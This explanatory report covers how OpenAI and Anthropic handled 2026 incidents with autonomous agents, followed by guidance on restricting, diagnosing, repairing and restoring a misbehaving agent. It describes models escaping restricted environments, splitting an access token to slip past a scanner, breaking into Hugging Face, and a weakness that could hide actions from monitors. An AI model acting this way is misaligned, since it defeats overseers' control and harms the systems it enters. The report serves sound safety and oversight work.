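The incidents at AI laboratories show how two companies chose among similar responses. They are indirect evidence about deployed agents because most of the pauses affected training, testing or internal use.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a staged response to violations by one model, a language model that could work alone for long periods. OpenAI had given some employees access to it. In one test, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its restricted environment and then posted the results on GitHub, the place given in the benchmark's own instructions to participants. In another case, when a scanner blocked the model from using an access token, it split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when the program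 ran.

OpenAI paused access and turned these failures into new tests. It trained the model to retain instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

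The replay is fairly weak evidence, because a model does not always repeat an action when somebody recreates the situation. The safeguards missed some supposedly minor actions, including a command to end every process the model had permission to end. The command failed to run only because it timed out.

OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026. The next day, OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI later wrote that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach, which implies that the agents ran without them. Repairing the safeguards around one model does little to prevent harm in work that those safeguards don't cover.

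After the breach, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company then reviewed each kind of work separately and let some of it resume under tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while work on products for customers continued. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety concerns.

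OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August under new requirements. OpenAI also prepared to release a new model, Astra, with its most advanced cybersecurity abilities limited at first to a small group of testers. One of Astra's tests, which OpenAI based on the Hugging Face breach, gave models the chance to attack the security systems around them instead of solving their task. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

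This is encouraging, but it covers one known failure. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, training and internal use resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

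The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that training resumed without internet access. It also reports that a pilot review by two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards. They had not verified these fixes, although OpenAI's judgement that it was safe to restart rested partly on them.

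During the September pause, OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns. KTVU reports that the company wanted to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. In safe policy improvement terms, OpenAI rejected a candidate and kept the version already in service. This usually costs less than withdrawing a model once customers depend on it.

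### How Anthropic responded

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic initially said, in August, that a general pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly halted its own. The company blamed its operational security, as well as its models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Better isolation of the tests would address only the operational security.

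During the pause, Anthropic introduced a detector for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*). According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company also reassigned some teams, which had to meet set security criteria before returning to their earlier work.

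Anthropic first reviewed 141,000 test runs and found three incidents, but that search missed a set of records from runs with internet access. Anthropic found the missing set while assembling records for METR, and it contained a fourth incident from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million records. An owner who repairs a policy after the first search may therefore be working from an incomplete list of faults.

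On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying no particular incident prompted the decision. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* describes a second measure, a 14-day wait before a new model can help build its successors. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days.

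### What the laboratories' responses cost

The published costs are too incomplete to show which response was cheapest. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays" to its research but gives no total. The outside estimate of $4 million to $15 million covers only the computing for the Hugging Face investigation.

Monitoring is the clearest continuing burden. OpenAI estimates that it uses about 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored. That may be worthwhile, but an operator has to plan for it. Abbas and colleagues warn that a system close to its computing limit may switch off a safety check to keep up with demand.

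Some of the harm also falls on users. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and tasks that appear unrelated to cybersecurity. The owner of a cooling plant would have a similar problem if a safety filter blocked many harmless changes in fan speed.

Anthropic's delay took time and staff effort. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that the company had moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei called the lost time "very substantial in a race", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Smaller research projects continued, which UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) says would offset part of the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but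 one day's price is weak evidence of how much a delay harms a company, especially one that had gone public 11 days earlier.

Without comparable violation rates from before and after each pause, outsiders cannot work out how much harm the pauses prevented. The accounts are more useful for showing the order in which the companies acted and what they missed.

### Conditions that favour each response

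Leaving the agent running unchanged is reasonable when the damage from its violations passes the earlier test for a positive budget, as when a cheap pump wears out slightly early. The owner also needs to have measured both the violation rate and the damage well, and to keep monitoring them.

A severe violation with an unknown cause favours shutdown, provided that the system has a safe state and a sound fallback. When damage happens fast, the owner also needs automatic limits, because even a well-prepared human response takes time. In August, OpenAI aimed to alert its staff within 30 minutes of a suspicious event and gave them another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before pausing the work. The work could therefore continue for up to an hour after the event, which is longer than Knight Capital's whole failure lasted.

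Replacing the policy makes sense for the deeper faults already described, such as a wrong reward or a missing sensor input, if the new one will be used long enough to recover its cost.

Incremental improvement suits an agent that is safe in most situations and has a fault that engineers can identify and reproduce.

### Restrict, diagnose, correct and restore

Owners seldom know on the day of a violation whether these conditions hold, so they usually do better to restrict the agent first, then find the cause, repair or replace the policy, and return control in stages.

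The restriction gives the owner time to find the cause. Ten more days of unchanged operation would use up the cooling plant's whole 90-day allowance under the 0.1% cap. Ten days on the fallback controller, with a handover in each direction, would use about 0.07% at the rates assumed earlier. Most of that comes from the two handovers, so a partial restriction may be safer still. For example, the owner could set a minimum fan speed on hot afternoons and leave the agent in control otherwise. Abbas and colleagues describe a similar limit for customer service, where an assistant may write an explanation of a refund but needs a separate check before issuing the refund.

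Diagnosis should cover all the agent's records, and Anthropic's fourth incident is a good example of why. The owner can then decide whether the fault is narrow enough to repair. Without a deadline for the repair, a temporary restriction can become permanent, and the owner keeps paying for an agent that does little.

Once the new version has passed its tests, the owner should write down what would count as a failed return. A useful rule is to hand the plant back to the fallback at the first violation. The chance that the trial causes an outage is then at most one in 200, no matter how often the policy would have gone on to break its limit. Under this rule, the owner needs to be only 92% confident at the start, instead of 97%, for the uncertain repair described above.

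The early stages can show quite quickly whether the repair has failed completely. About 150 days without a violation, added up across all sites, would rule out the old rate of one violation in 50 days with 95% confidence. An owner with ten plants could start with one in mild weather, then add hotter days and more sites. If the repaired policy has a fault that a heatwave would trigger at every plant at once, the first stage exposes only one plant to it instead of all ten.
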